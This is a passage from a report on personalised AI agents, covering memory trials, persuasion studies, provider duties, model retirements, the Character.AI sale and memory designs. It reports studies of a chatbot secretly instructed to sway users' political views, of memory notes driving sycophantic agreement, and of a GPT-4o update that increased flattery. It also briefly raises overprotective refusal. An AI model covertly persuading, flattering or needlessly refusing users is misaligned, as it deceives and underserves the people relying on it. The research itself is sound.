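The memory group may also have told the AI more about themselves. A language model counted statements in which participants shared a feeling, opinion, experience or personal fact. The count rose over the five days in every group, but about 60% faster in the memory group than in the control group. The memory group's average count was about 10% higher, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Yet people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the others did.

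This result is also exploratory, and it may have a simple explanation. A model with a record of yesterday's quarrel with a sister can ask how things are going, and the answer will count as a disclosure. Over a year, however, even a small effect could build up, because whatever a user discloses goes into the user model and gives the agent more to ask about. Users who don't notice that they are disclosing more have no particular reason to check what the agent has stored.

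The researchers asked participants before and after the trial how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert such as a therapist. After the trial, participants were most comfortable with the chatbot. The paper reports that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. On a seven-point scale, the survey group ended 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the control group did. The difference for friends was 0.25 points and was not statistically significant.

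The researchers tentatively suggest that a model with a large file of questionnaire answers seems like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and can more easily take a person's place. This doesn't fit the control group, whose comfort with people also fell even though their model recalled nothing. Five days of talking to an AI about relationships might be enough to cause the fall, but the trial had no group without AI, so other explanations are possible.

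People in all three groups also came to find it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from AI, and to share intimate information with it. The two personalised groups ended up slightly less approving of seeking advice from AI than the control group was.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also varied the AI's memory. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory had no effect on how appealing they found the model or on their wellbeing. It moved them about 3 points on a 100-point scale from seeing the AI as a tool towards seeing it as a friend, while a warm manner moved them about 14 points.

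### Repetition doesn't always bring people closer

People don't always grow closer to a chatbot by using it more, so memory's small effect doesn't mean that repetition is the real cause of attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Participants found the chatbot less socially attractive as time went on, and told it less about themselves. *Private Etymology* (2026), which also discusses the experiment, concludes that a chatbot can become predictable or repetitive instead of the relationship growing richer. Croes and Antheunis published their results in 2021, before today's language models, so participants may have become bored sooner than they would now.

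Repetition also teaches people how to use a system. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) studied a companion agent for 14 days and found that participants' opening accounts of their troubles got about 3% shorter each day. Their average rating of the agent's helpfulness still rose, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They seem to have learned which details to give the agent. Ruth probably asks better questions in December than she did in January, for the same reason. Her growing confidence in the agent could therefore come partly from her skill in using it, which is a better reason for confidence than habit.

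### The flood-barrier experiment

Personal information might still make an agent more persuasive, even if it doesn't make people feel closer to it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with a decision nobody could already have an opinion on. The researchers told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

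They then put questions to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It made the same arguments to everyone, but its style varied. For one group, it explained its points with analogies from each participant's work, studies or hobbies. For a second, it used greetings, praise and emojis. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. Everyone then made the decision again.

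| Assistant's style | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plainest assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. The reduction was smaller when the assistant was only tailored or only warm, but an assistant that was both did not differ significantly from the plain one. Style made no detectable difference to people's decisions. Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 166 (57%) rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected it switched to approval.

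Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments by adding about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget. They also suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. They tested neither idea, and dilution cannot explain why tailoring did not weaken the warm assistant.

More than half of the approvers gave up the experts' recommendation after a short chat, but the assistant spoke last, the experts could not reply, and the flood risk was hypothetical. No comparison group reconsidered the decision without an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. The scenario also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that anyone over-relied on the assistant.

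The tailoring was also much cruder than a specialist agent's can be. The assistant announced that it would explain things in terms of the person's background, but the facts stayed the same. Ruth, who does a school's accounts, might have read about flood risk as an item in the school budget. When her health agent takes account of methotrexate, by contrast, the advice itself changes. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can be persuasive without personal information, but not that relevant personal information has no effect.

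### Personalised political persuasion

Researchers have tested personalisation on the largest scale in political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about political issues. In some conversations, they gave the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In others, they also used details such as age, gender and party to train the model or choose its replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point. Simply instructing the model to supply facts and evidence did more, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6.

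Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) is often cited as evidence that personalisation does help, but its estimate of that effect is very uncertain. People debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 82% higher than in a debate between two people. Without that information they were 21% higher, which was not statistically significant. Both figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so the effect of personalisation is the difference between them, estimated from about 150 debates per condition.

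Language models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), coached human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Information is normally a good reason to change your mind, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. For someone who can't check the claims, a long, detailed answer could be riskier than one that mentions them by name.

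### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A familiar agent could also influence its user through small remarks over many conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 American voters. Participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. Those who already used another AI could bring over a document with their preferences. Over those weeks, average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

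For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot over the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, opinions shifted by about 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

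The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect on those who did see the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot more chances received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations gave it few, but they were no more persuaded. The effect also did not grow from week to week. It looked somewhat larger among people who had given the chatbot a chance within a day of the final survey. This suggests that the effect of brief remarks fades instead of adding up, although the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent chance.

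This is fairly reassuring about general chatbots and politics, but less so about specialist agents. Almost every conversation with a finance agent is about money, so an agent instructed to favour a certain kind of investment would usually have a chance to promote it. The user would also be asking what to do, so the agent's answer would be more like the open conversation than a passing remark. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, so they did notice something. But they could compare its remarks with an opinion they already held, whereas people often ask a specialist agent about things on which they have no opinion.

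The experiment also doesn't show whether a familiar chatbot persuades people more easily than a new one, because everyone had the same four weeks to get used to their chatbot. The covert effect was larger among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### From five days to several years

The two trials that varied memory are large and randomised, and they largely agree. They give fairly good evidence that, in the first month, people don't like a chatbot much more, or feel much closer to it, just because it remembers them. But the DeepMind trial's null result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Without memory, closeness rose by 0.15 points a day, and memory could have slowed that daily rise by about 0.03 points or sped it up by about 0.09.

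Closeness can't keep growing by 0.15 points a day, because the average person would reach the top of the seven-point scale in about three weeks. Even if memory makes no difference in the first few days, it might still affect where closeness levels off, or how long it lasts once the novelty has gone. The trial by Kirk and colleagues makes such an effect less likely in the first month, but it provides no evidence about the second year.

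Both trials also fixed how often people talked to the AI. Suppose that

closeness after n conversations ≈ starting closeness + (r + m) × n

where r is the rise per conversation without memory and m is what memory adds. The trials estimate m, and it seems to be small. But outside a trial, memory could also change n. Someone who doesn't have to explain her illness every time may ask more questions. If memory led her to have eight conversations in a week instead of five, her closeness would rise by an extra 0.45 points at the DeepMind rate, even if m were zero. No experiment described here measured this indirect effect, and it could well be the larger of the two.

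The amount and kind of information matter as well. By the fifth day, the DeepMind model had at most 80 minutes of earlier conversation, while Ruth's agent has a year of conversations and her blood results. Neither trial connected medical or financial records, and personalisation didn't make the advice in the DeepMind trial seem any more useful. In the Google study of health records, by contrast, even a short summary of a patient's history made answers considerably more helpful. If an agent's memory leads to better advice, as it may have with Ruth's early blood test in July, users have good reason to trust it more. We can learn little from the trials about this kind of trust, or about whether it spreads to questions the agent handles badly.

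Participants were also paid to talk about subjects they had not chosen. Ruth asks when she is worried or in pain, and a reply that takes account of her history may mean more to her then. But people who keep an agent for years probably liked it from the start, so a survey of long-term users would tend to exaggerate the effect of memory.

People can also feel remembered when they aren't. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants had a model with no memory. Those whose model was warm rated it 13 points more personalised than those whose model was cool. This may partly explain why real memory added so little. If Ruth's agent had started afresh every night but kept its kind manner, she might have grown just as fond of it in the first few weeks. By December, though, she might have been so tired of explaining about the methotrexate that she rang the nurse instead.

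## What does the provider owe the user, and what if it changes or closes the agent?

If Ruth's agent became short with her, the cause would probably be a decision at the company behind it. She could ask her rheumatologist why he had become short with her, but her questions to the agent would not reach the people who made that decision. The provider can also raise the agent's price or close it. In the formula answer = g(q, m), Ruth supplies the question q and much of the information in the user model m. The provider controls g, which is the language model and the software around it, and decides how to store m and who else may have a copy.

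### The argument from unilateral power

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that this arrangement is a moral problem even when the provider means well. In a friendship, each person's words and actions are their own. Nobody outside the friendship can dictate how either person responds, or replace one of them while the friendship continues. An AI companion meets none of these conditions, because its provider can rewrite it at any time. The user also cannot confront the provider in the conversation, because only the companion can reply. Lange calls this combination *unilateral relationship revision power*.

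Novelists have this power over characters that readers love, so it is not wrong in itself. Lange thinks it becomes wrong when a company designs a product to make people expect commitment from it. He compares this to a human financial adviser who wins a client's trust over months of attentive advice. Even without a formal promise, the adviser then has obligations to the client, because encouraging someone to rely on you creates them. If the adviser was following the firm's scripts for building trust, the firm has obligations too. Lange adds that a firm that met these obligations, with fair compensation and proper notice, would still do something objectionable if it kept encouraging a personal reliance that it could not honour. Large enough benefits could outweigh this objection but would not remove it.

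Suppose the agent tells Ruth in December that it will always be there for her. That statement is not a commitment, and she is not talking to the people who control what happens to the things she confides. If an update spoils the conversations that had helped her through the nights, the agent cannot meaningfully apologise, because it did not make the decision.

Lange argues that providers still have obligations when users know they are using a product and its terms of service mention possible changes. He says the design encourages users to form these expectations despite what they know. He also points out that an adviser does not escape her obligations by writing "no fiduciary relationship is intended" into a contract.

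Lange applies the argument to AI therapists, tutors and assistants with long memories as well as companions. But the part about reliance that cannot be honoured concerns the norms of personal relationships, which he separates from ordinary standards of service. Ruth's agent mostly invites her to expect good advice, so the part about obligations fits her case better, and the rest applies mainly to her messages at night. Lange allows for a weaker version of the wrong when a provider foresees that people will use a general product as a companion and lets them.

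### Doctors retire and clinics close

Ruth could also lose her rheumatologist. Lange responds that a patient whose doctor retires begins a new relationship with the next doctor, whereas a user whose AI system is updated continues the old relationship with a different system.

This matters for over-trust. Ruth would judge a new rheumatologist afresh, and might check his first few suggestions with the nurse. After an update, her agent would have the same name and the same records, so she would probably keep the confidence she gained from the blood test in July. If the new model handled missed doses worse than the old one, nothing would prompt her to check. This is a concern even for people who think that talk of relationships with software is confused.

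The objection still has some force. A clinic's owners can shorten appointments, and an insurer can stop paying for a drug. Either could change how a doctor treats Ruth without ending the relationship, and she could not confront the insurer in the consulting room. Lange would say this influence is only partial. Parents can ask a nanny to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else. The difference is real but seems to be one of degree.

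A provider's power to change an agent can also protect users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people more, then withdrew it within days. Lange wants providers to give notice of updates that alter an agent's manner, with a period in which users can opt out, and he suggests independent review of updates that affect established users. An exemption for urgent safety repairs would be sensible, because otherwise users could opt out of them. Lange doesn't propose a ban on changing established agents, which would have prevented the GPT-4o update but could also have delayed the repair of an older fault. If a service closes, the provider should help people move and let them take their history, which is roughly what makes a doctor's retirement tolerable for patients.

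### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed sexually explicit role-play from the app. Some users found that companions they had talked to for months had become "cold" or seemed like a different person. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research linking the change to mourning and worse mental health, even though users could still talk to their companions. It also describes a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some of them spoke of deletion and others of a death. Most participants in such studies cared a great deal about their companions, so the findings show how badly a change can affect someone but not how often it does.

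GPT-4o is a closer comparison for a specialist agent, because most people used it for ordinary purposes. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it within days after protests. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On January 29, 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

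Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Posts that described a loss of choice tended to use the language of rights, and Lai concludes that the way OpenAI imposed the change helped turn private complaints into a protest. This is plausible, but some link was almost inevitable because complaining about lost choice is so similar to demanding a right to choose.

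*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the whole dispute, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages. A model sorted the posts, and 22,879 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, often more than one.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
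| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, all using a hashtag that called for the model's return, so they cannot show what most users thought. Among these posts, shared history came last. ChatGPT's memories belong to the service rather than to one model, so OpenAI had changed the model, g, and left the memory, m, largely alone. Many of the people who protested apparently missed something other than the stored facts. Someone with a health agent might care less about style and more about whether the new model still gives good advice on her drugs.

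*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that a few preferred the replacement, GPT-5. One was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

When OpenAI announced the final removal of GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the company was counting from the roughly 800 million weekly users it had reported a few months earlier. The share was bound to be small because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. The company said it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It then removed GPT-5.1 on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 as a replacement had to adjust again.

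Two weeks' notice is short for someone who relies on a model for work or comfort. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no companion platform has deliberately designed how users' relationships with its companions end, and that people seem to find more closure when they end the relationship themselves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that few norms or rules require companies to plan for a shutdown. But providers are not always free to keep an agent as it was. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examines companions in China that changed because of new national rules. Users who moved to another provider faced the same restrictions.

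### The sale of Character.AI

A different company may soon hold the conversations of Character.AI's users, which did not happen to users of GPT-4o when they lost that model. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, and then put its platform up for auction.

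Character.AI's sale included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale also included IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some people had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that played therapists and doctors. Their chats are probably the closest thing in the sale to a health agent's records.

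Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). State attorneys general proposed nine conditions to protect user data, but the company's 48-page sale form included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On November 24, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia announced that they opposed the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling the chats, and that the contract would let the buyer ignore the old privacy policy and refuse requests to delete data. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it.

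Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated December 2, the company says that the buyer will keep the platform running and that users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. A court still has to approve the sale, and hearings are planned for December 7 and 8. The company expects to complete the sale at the end of the month.

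Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands. But the attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, and some of those people are now adults. The announcement does not explain what will happen to those chats. It describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but lists no limits on what the buyer may do with adults' conversations.

The case also shows that continuity and privacy can conflict. A user who wants to keep her companion needs the new owner to have her history, but a user who left two years ago gains nothing from the transfer. Asking each person before moving their data would serve both, although people who had stopped reading the company's emails would lose their history. A health agent's provider could put this consent requirement in its contract before it had any financial trouble. A promise in a privacy policy may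 not be enough, since Character.AI had one.

### The cost of leaving

An unhappy user can leave or complain. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users complained, but complaints did not stop it from retiring the model in February 2026. Leaving is more dependable if it is not too difficult or expensive.

Suppose Ruth finds a rival agent as good as her own. Let s be the one-off cost of moving, d the amount she would save each month, and T the number of months she expects to use the new agent. Moving pays only if

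d × T > s

If she values the trouble of moving at $240 and plans to stay for two years, the rival has to be more than $10 a month cheaper. Her current provider could therefore charge $30 for a service that costs $20 elsewhere without giving her a good financial reason to leave. It could also let the quality fall by a similar amount. These numbers are invented, but s is likely to grow as her history with the agent gets longer. Wu cites research making the related point that people who cannot take their data with them have less bargaining power when a service changes its price or terms.

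The provider is not to blame for everything that makes an agent hard to leave. Ruth's agent may have become hard to leave because its knowledge of her improves its advice, just as patients find it hard to leave a doctor who knows them well. The provider is more responsible for obstacles it could easily reduce, for instance by offering a complete export in a format that rivals can read.

Much of a user model is text, which people can copy. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study moved companions from ChatGPT to services such as Claude, Grok and Gemini by pasting in long memory logs and custom instructions. Some doubted whether the companion would survive the move. One accepted that "he would be a little bit different", and another found the new version a little less poetic. A third moved her companion to a model on her own computer. No outside company could rewrite a companion like that,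 so Lange's argument would not apply to it, but few patients could run and maintain a good health agent themselves.

A specialist agent should be easier to move than a companion, because its tone matters less than its facts. Ruth's blood results are still at the clinic, so she could link them to the new agent. But she could lose what the software worked out from a year of conversations. If she moved only her notes, the new agent would not have the conversations behind them. Newer versions of ChatGPT's memory also make the notes harder to obtain, because users can apparently no longer export separate entries.

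Mistakes would carry over to the new agent too. It would treat "Does not want injections" as fact, with no record that Ruth was complaining about a sore arm at the time. But she might read the notes before handing them over and finally notice the error.

Emotional dependence also makes an agent harder to leave, and exporting the user's data does not change that. A user who knows that a rival gives better advice may still stay because she would miss the agent she has. The provider could then profit from her attachment even if it never tried to create it.

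### Should AI advisers be fiduciaries?

Lange's safeguards mostly concern what happens when an agent changes. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes a broader remedy: holding conversational AI to the fiduciary duties of a lawyer, doctor or investment adviser. An earlier proposal based such duties on the power companies gain from holding people's information. Erickson bases them on design, arguing that a company that makes software behave like an attentive adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities.

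Applied to Ruth's agent, the duties could look like this:

| Duty | What it would require | What could conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Putting Ruth's interests before the provider's, and disclosing or avoiding conflicts | Payments from a drug company, or a target for how often she returns |
| Care | Taking reasonable steps to make the advice sound | Releasing an update without testing its answers about doses |
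| Confidentiality | Sharing what she says only with her permission, except in rare cases such as a criminal investigation | Selling her conversations to advertisers or a new owner |

Advertising is the clearest conflict of interest, because an agent could favour an advertiser's product without Ruth knowing. Erickson would require the agent to disclose a conflict whenever a reasonable person would consider it compromised, and to decline to answer if the conflict was serious enough. For example, if payday lenders funded its provider, an agent asked about small-business loans would have to say so.

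Disclosure alone may not achieve much. Ruth would know to be wary, but not which part of the answer to doubt. In the laboratory markets for credence goods, liability protected customers far better than transparency did. That is a reason to ban some payments, at least for agents that give medical or financial advice.

Engagement targets are harder to deal with because nobody pays for a particular answer. Suppose Ruth writes at three in the morning, and the most helpful reply is a short one suggesting that she wake her husband and ring the clinic when it opens. She would then send fewer messages. A provider that rewards its software for longer conversations or more frequent visits would gradually discourage such replies, even if no employee intended to. Erickson would let companies pursue engagement only where it does not harm the user's interests.

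Erickson argues that a duty of loyalty makes sense even if a chatbot is a tool, because unlike most tools it gives personal advice. In any case, the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent. This seems right, but it leaves open how to divide the duty when one company makes the model and another sells the health service built on it. It seems natural for the company that deals with the patient to be responsible to her, and it could then claim against its supplier.

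A loyal agent might also be overprotective. If Ruth asked which vape is best, it might refuse to tell her. Erickson thinks it should warn her but still answer, and refuse only in extreme cases. Human advisers face the same problem and mostly manage it, but they can be questioned about their reasons. A provider that decides what is best for millions of users has much more influence than any doctor, and could present its own commercial caution as loyalty.

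Erickson responds to doubts about feasibility by noting that law firms and medical practices already operate under such duties. These businesses also have owners who want a profit, which partly answers the concern that a company's directors cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users. But a law firm can decline a client when it has a conflict of interest, and it usually earns its money from the people it advises. The provider of a free chatbot supported by advertising would have to change its business much more to meet these duties.

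Even a strict duty of loyalty would not have helped Ruth in September. The agent left out injections because of a mistaken note, not because the provider gained from it, and Erickson accepts that fiduciaries make honest mistakes. Her complaint would be about care rather than loyalty, and would be at least as hard to prove as a claim against a doctor.

### The law in December 2026

According to Erickson, fiduciary duties do not currently extend to conversational AI. American law instead addresses it through rules for particular products, older laws on consumers and professions, and a growing number of lawsuits.

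California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person could be misled, and requires providers to have safeguards for vulnerable users. Shi and colleagues consider its definition of a companion chatbot reasonably broad but want the law to clearly cover general systems such as ChatGPT. It is even less clear whether the law covers specialist agents. Ruth's agent sustains a relationship over many conversations, but its provider could argue that it supplies health information rather than company. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires companions to regularly remind people that they are not talking to a human.

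State laws on companion chatbots can matter when a company is sold. In the Character.AI case, the attorneys general argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards these laws require.

States also restrict who may practise certain professions. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy, though it lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work. It is less clear whether such restrictions cover a general chatbot that answers a legal or medical question. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, accusing it of practising law without a licence, and the case could help to clarify this.

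Conversations with an agent may not stay confidential in court. What a client tells a lawyer is normally privileged, so the other side cannot demand it as evidence. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that this protection did not cover material a defendant had prepared with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. Other courts may rule differently, but someone in a dispute would be unwise to discuss it as freely with a finance agent as with a lawyer.

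State governments have begun to sue as well. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states. Unlike Winters's suit over his blood clots, these cases do not depend on one person's medical history. If the states win, the courts could order changes that affect every user.

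Utah is instead letting an AI system prescribe under supervision. On October 5 it began a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

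Loosening oversight in stages lets a regulator learn from real patients while limiting harm, but the number of cases checked is small. If the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in 100 cases (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for prescribing acne cream but probably not methotrexate. If the provider updates the system, the count might need to start again, because the physician checked the earlier version.

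### Regulating years of use

Utah's physician can judge whether a prescription was right but can't tell whether a patient has stopped talking to her family. Shi and colleagues argue that SB 243 has the same limitation, because it deals with harms that can occur within a single conversation. Each of Ruth's messages in December, and each reply, might be harmless even though the habit left her more isolated.

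They would therefore regulate how people's use of an agent develops over time. Providers would have to warn people at sign-up that the agent may end up giving emotional support, and that this could change whom they turn to later. The agent would tell users when a conversation moved from a practical task to emotional support, and would sometimes encourage them to talk to a friend, relative or professional. Providers could not use emotional conversations to meet engagement targets, and would have to limit how much the agent remembered from those conversations. The largest providers would also have to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with more loneliness or less contact with other people.

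Of these proposals, looking beyond companion apps has fairly strong support, because a month of personal or open-ended conversations with ordinary ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in AI. Limiting memory has weaker support, because memory made little difference to how close people felt to the agent in the trials that varied it. A limit could also do harm if Ruth mentioned a new symptom while she was upset and the agent forgot it. Her conversations about pain are practical and emotional at once, so a notice marking the change from one to the other might appear every night, and she would soon ignore it.

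An audit could not establish harm just by comparing heavy users with light ones, because loneliness can lead to heavy use. Providers already control who receives which version of an agent, so a regulator could require them to assign some changes at random among consenting users, then follow those who got each change and those who didn't for a year or more. This would give much better evidence of harm, but it would require collecting information about users' friendships and moods, and the rules would have to cover who keeps that information if the provider goes bankrupt.

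## Which designs reduce over-trust and dependence?

A provider can improve its agent without waiting for a regulator to order a long trial, by changing what the software saves and shows to the model, how the model talks to the user, and what happens before the user acts on an answer. Researchers have tested some of these changes, while others are only proposals. The tests mostly used general models and lasted a few weeks at most, so even good results may not hold for a specialist agent that someone keeps for years.

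### Changing what the agent remembers

In the MIST benchmark, memory software often saved a user's mistake and left out the assistant's correction. Bensal and colleagues tested three remedies on Mem0, the product with the worst results. The first warned the model that its notes might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second made the software take notes on the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the notes with a short prose summary of who had said what.

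| Memory design | Switched to the user's wrong answer (moral questions) | Switched to the user's wrong answer (science and medicine) | Score for recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mem0 notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Notes with a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes on both sides | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

All three remedies reduced sycophancy. The warning also made recall slightly worse, but the other two did not. The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so their advantage did not come from giving the model more text.

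The two better remedies have drawbacks that these scores don't measure. To make Mem0 record the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled every message as the user's. The notes then tended to merge the mistake and the correction into one belief, so Ruth's file might record that she considers a double dose both safe and dangerous. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, and Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as histories grow. That is a serious problem for a patient whose drugs change over the years. The researchers think recording both the user's belief and the assistant's reply, each correctly labelled, would be better, but they did not test this.

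An easier change is to present the notes as earlier conversation. Averaged over three memory products, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's wrong moral answer 31.2% of the time when it received notes in the usual format, and 20.0% of the time when the same notes appeared as earlier conversation.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict which notes would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, hoping to filter those notes out. Most of the classifiers scored below 70% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, and the researchers gave up on the approach.

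Labelling seems better than leaving things out under a simple rule, such as saving facts about the user but not her opinions. That rule would keep out Ruth's belief that she can double a dose, but a doctor would want to know about that belief so that he could check she now understands the danger. Preferences are also opinions, and an agent that forgot them all would be tiresome to use.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, takes a similar approach. Under the October 2026 version, models should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news article. If the software had marked "Does not want injections" as an inference, Ruth's agent would have had a reason to ask her about it.

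### Withholding, separating and showing information

A more drastic option is to withhold the user's profile when she asks a factual question. In MIST, GPT-5.2 got 94.8% of the moral questions right with no memory, compared with 83.0% when it had the summaries. Its scores on science and medicine were about the same with or without them. The test favours withholding, because the user was always mistaken and the memory contained little that would help answer the questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile caused inappropriate agreement most often when it came directly before the question. Placing it earlier might therefore help a little, but they did not test this as a remedy.

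Few of a patient's questions can be answered from general facts alone. Whether Ruth can skip a dose, for example, depends on her blood results and other drugs. In Google's study of health records, a short medical summary made answers much more helpful. A sensible compromise would be to tell the model about her drugs and results but not her beliefs and hopes. This is still only a proposal, and the software would have to separate the two kinds of information reliably.

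Keeping an agent's memories of different areas of a user's life separate would stop her schooldays from coming up in an answer about her blood pressure. OpenAI tried this with the first version of its health service but later let users remove the barrier, because people don't sort their questions as neatly as the design required. Separation can also keep important information out of a health answer, such as an ulcer that Ruth mentioned only while asking for a recipe.

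Showing users what information the agent used would deal more directly with Ruth's problem in September. The agent could tell her when a note had ruled out an option, for example, "I haven't suggested injections because I have a note that you don't want them." She could have corrected the note in a few seconds. A list of sources under the answer would be less useful and might not be enough, because she had no reason to look at it.

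The Model Spec only partly supports this. It tells models not to make unsupported claims about what they have saved, deleted or forgotten. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the new guidance as telling the model to work personal information into answers "silently or naturally" when possible. This makes answers read more smoothly, but it also makes a mistaken note harder to notice.

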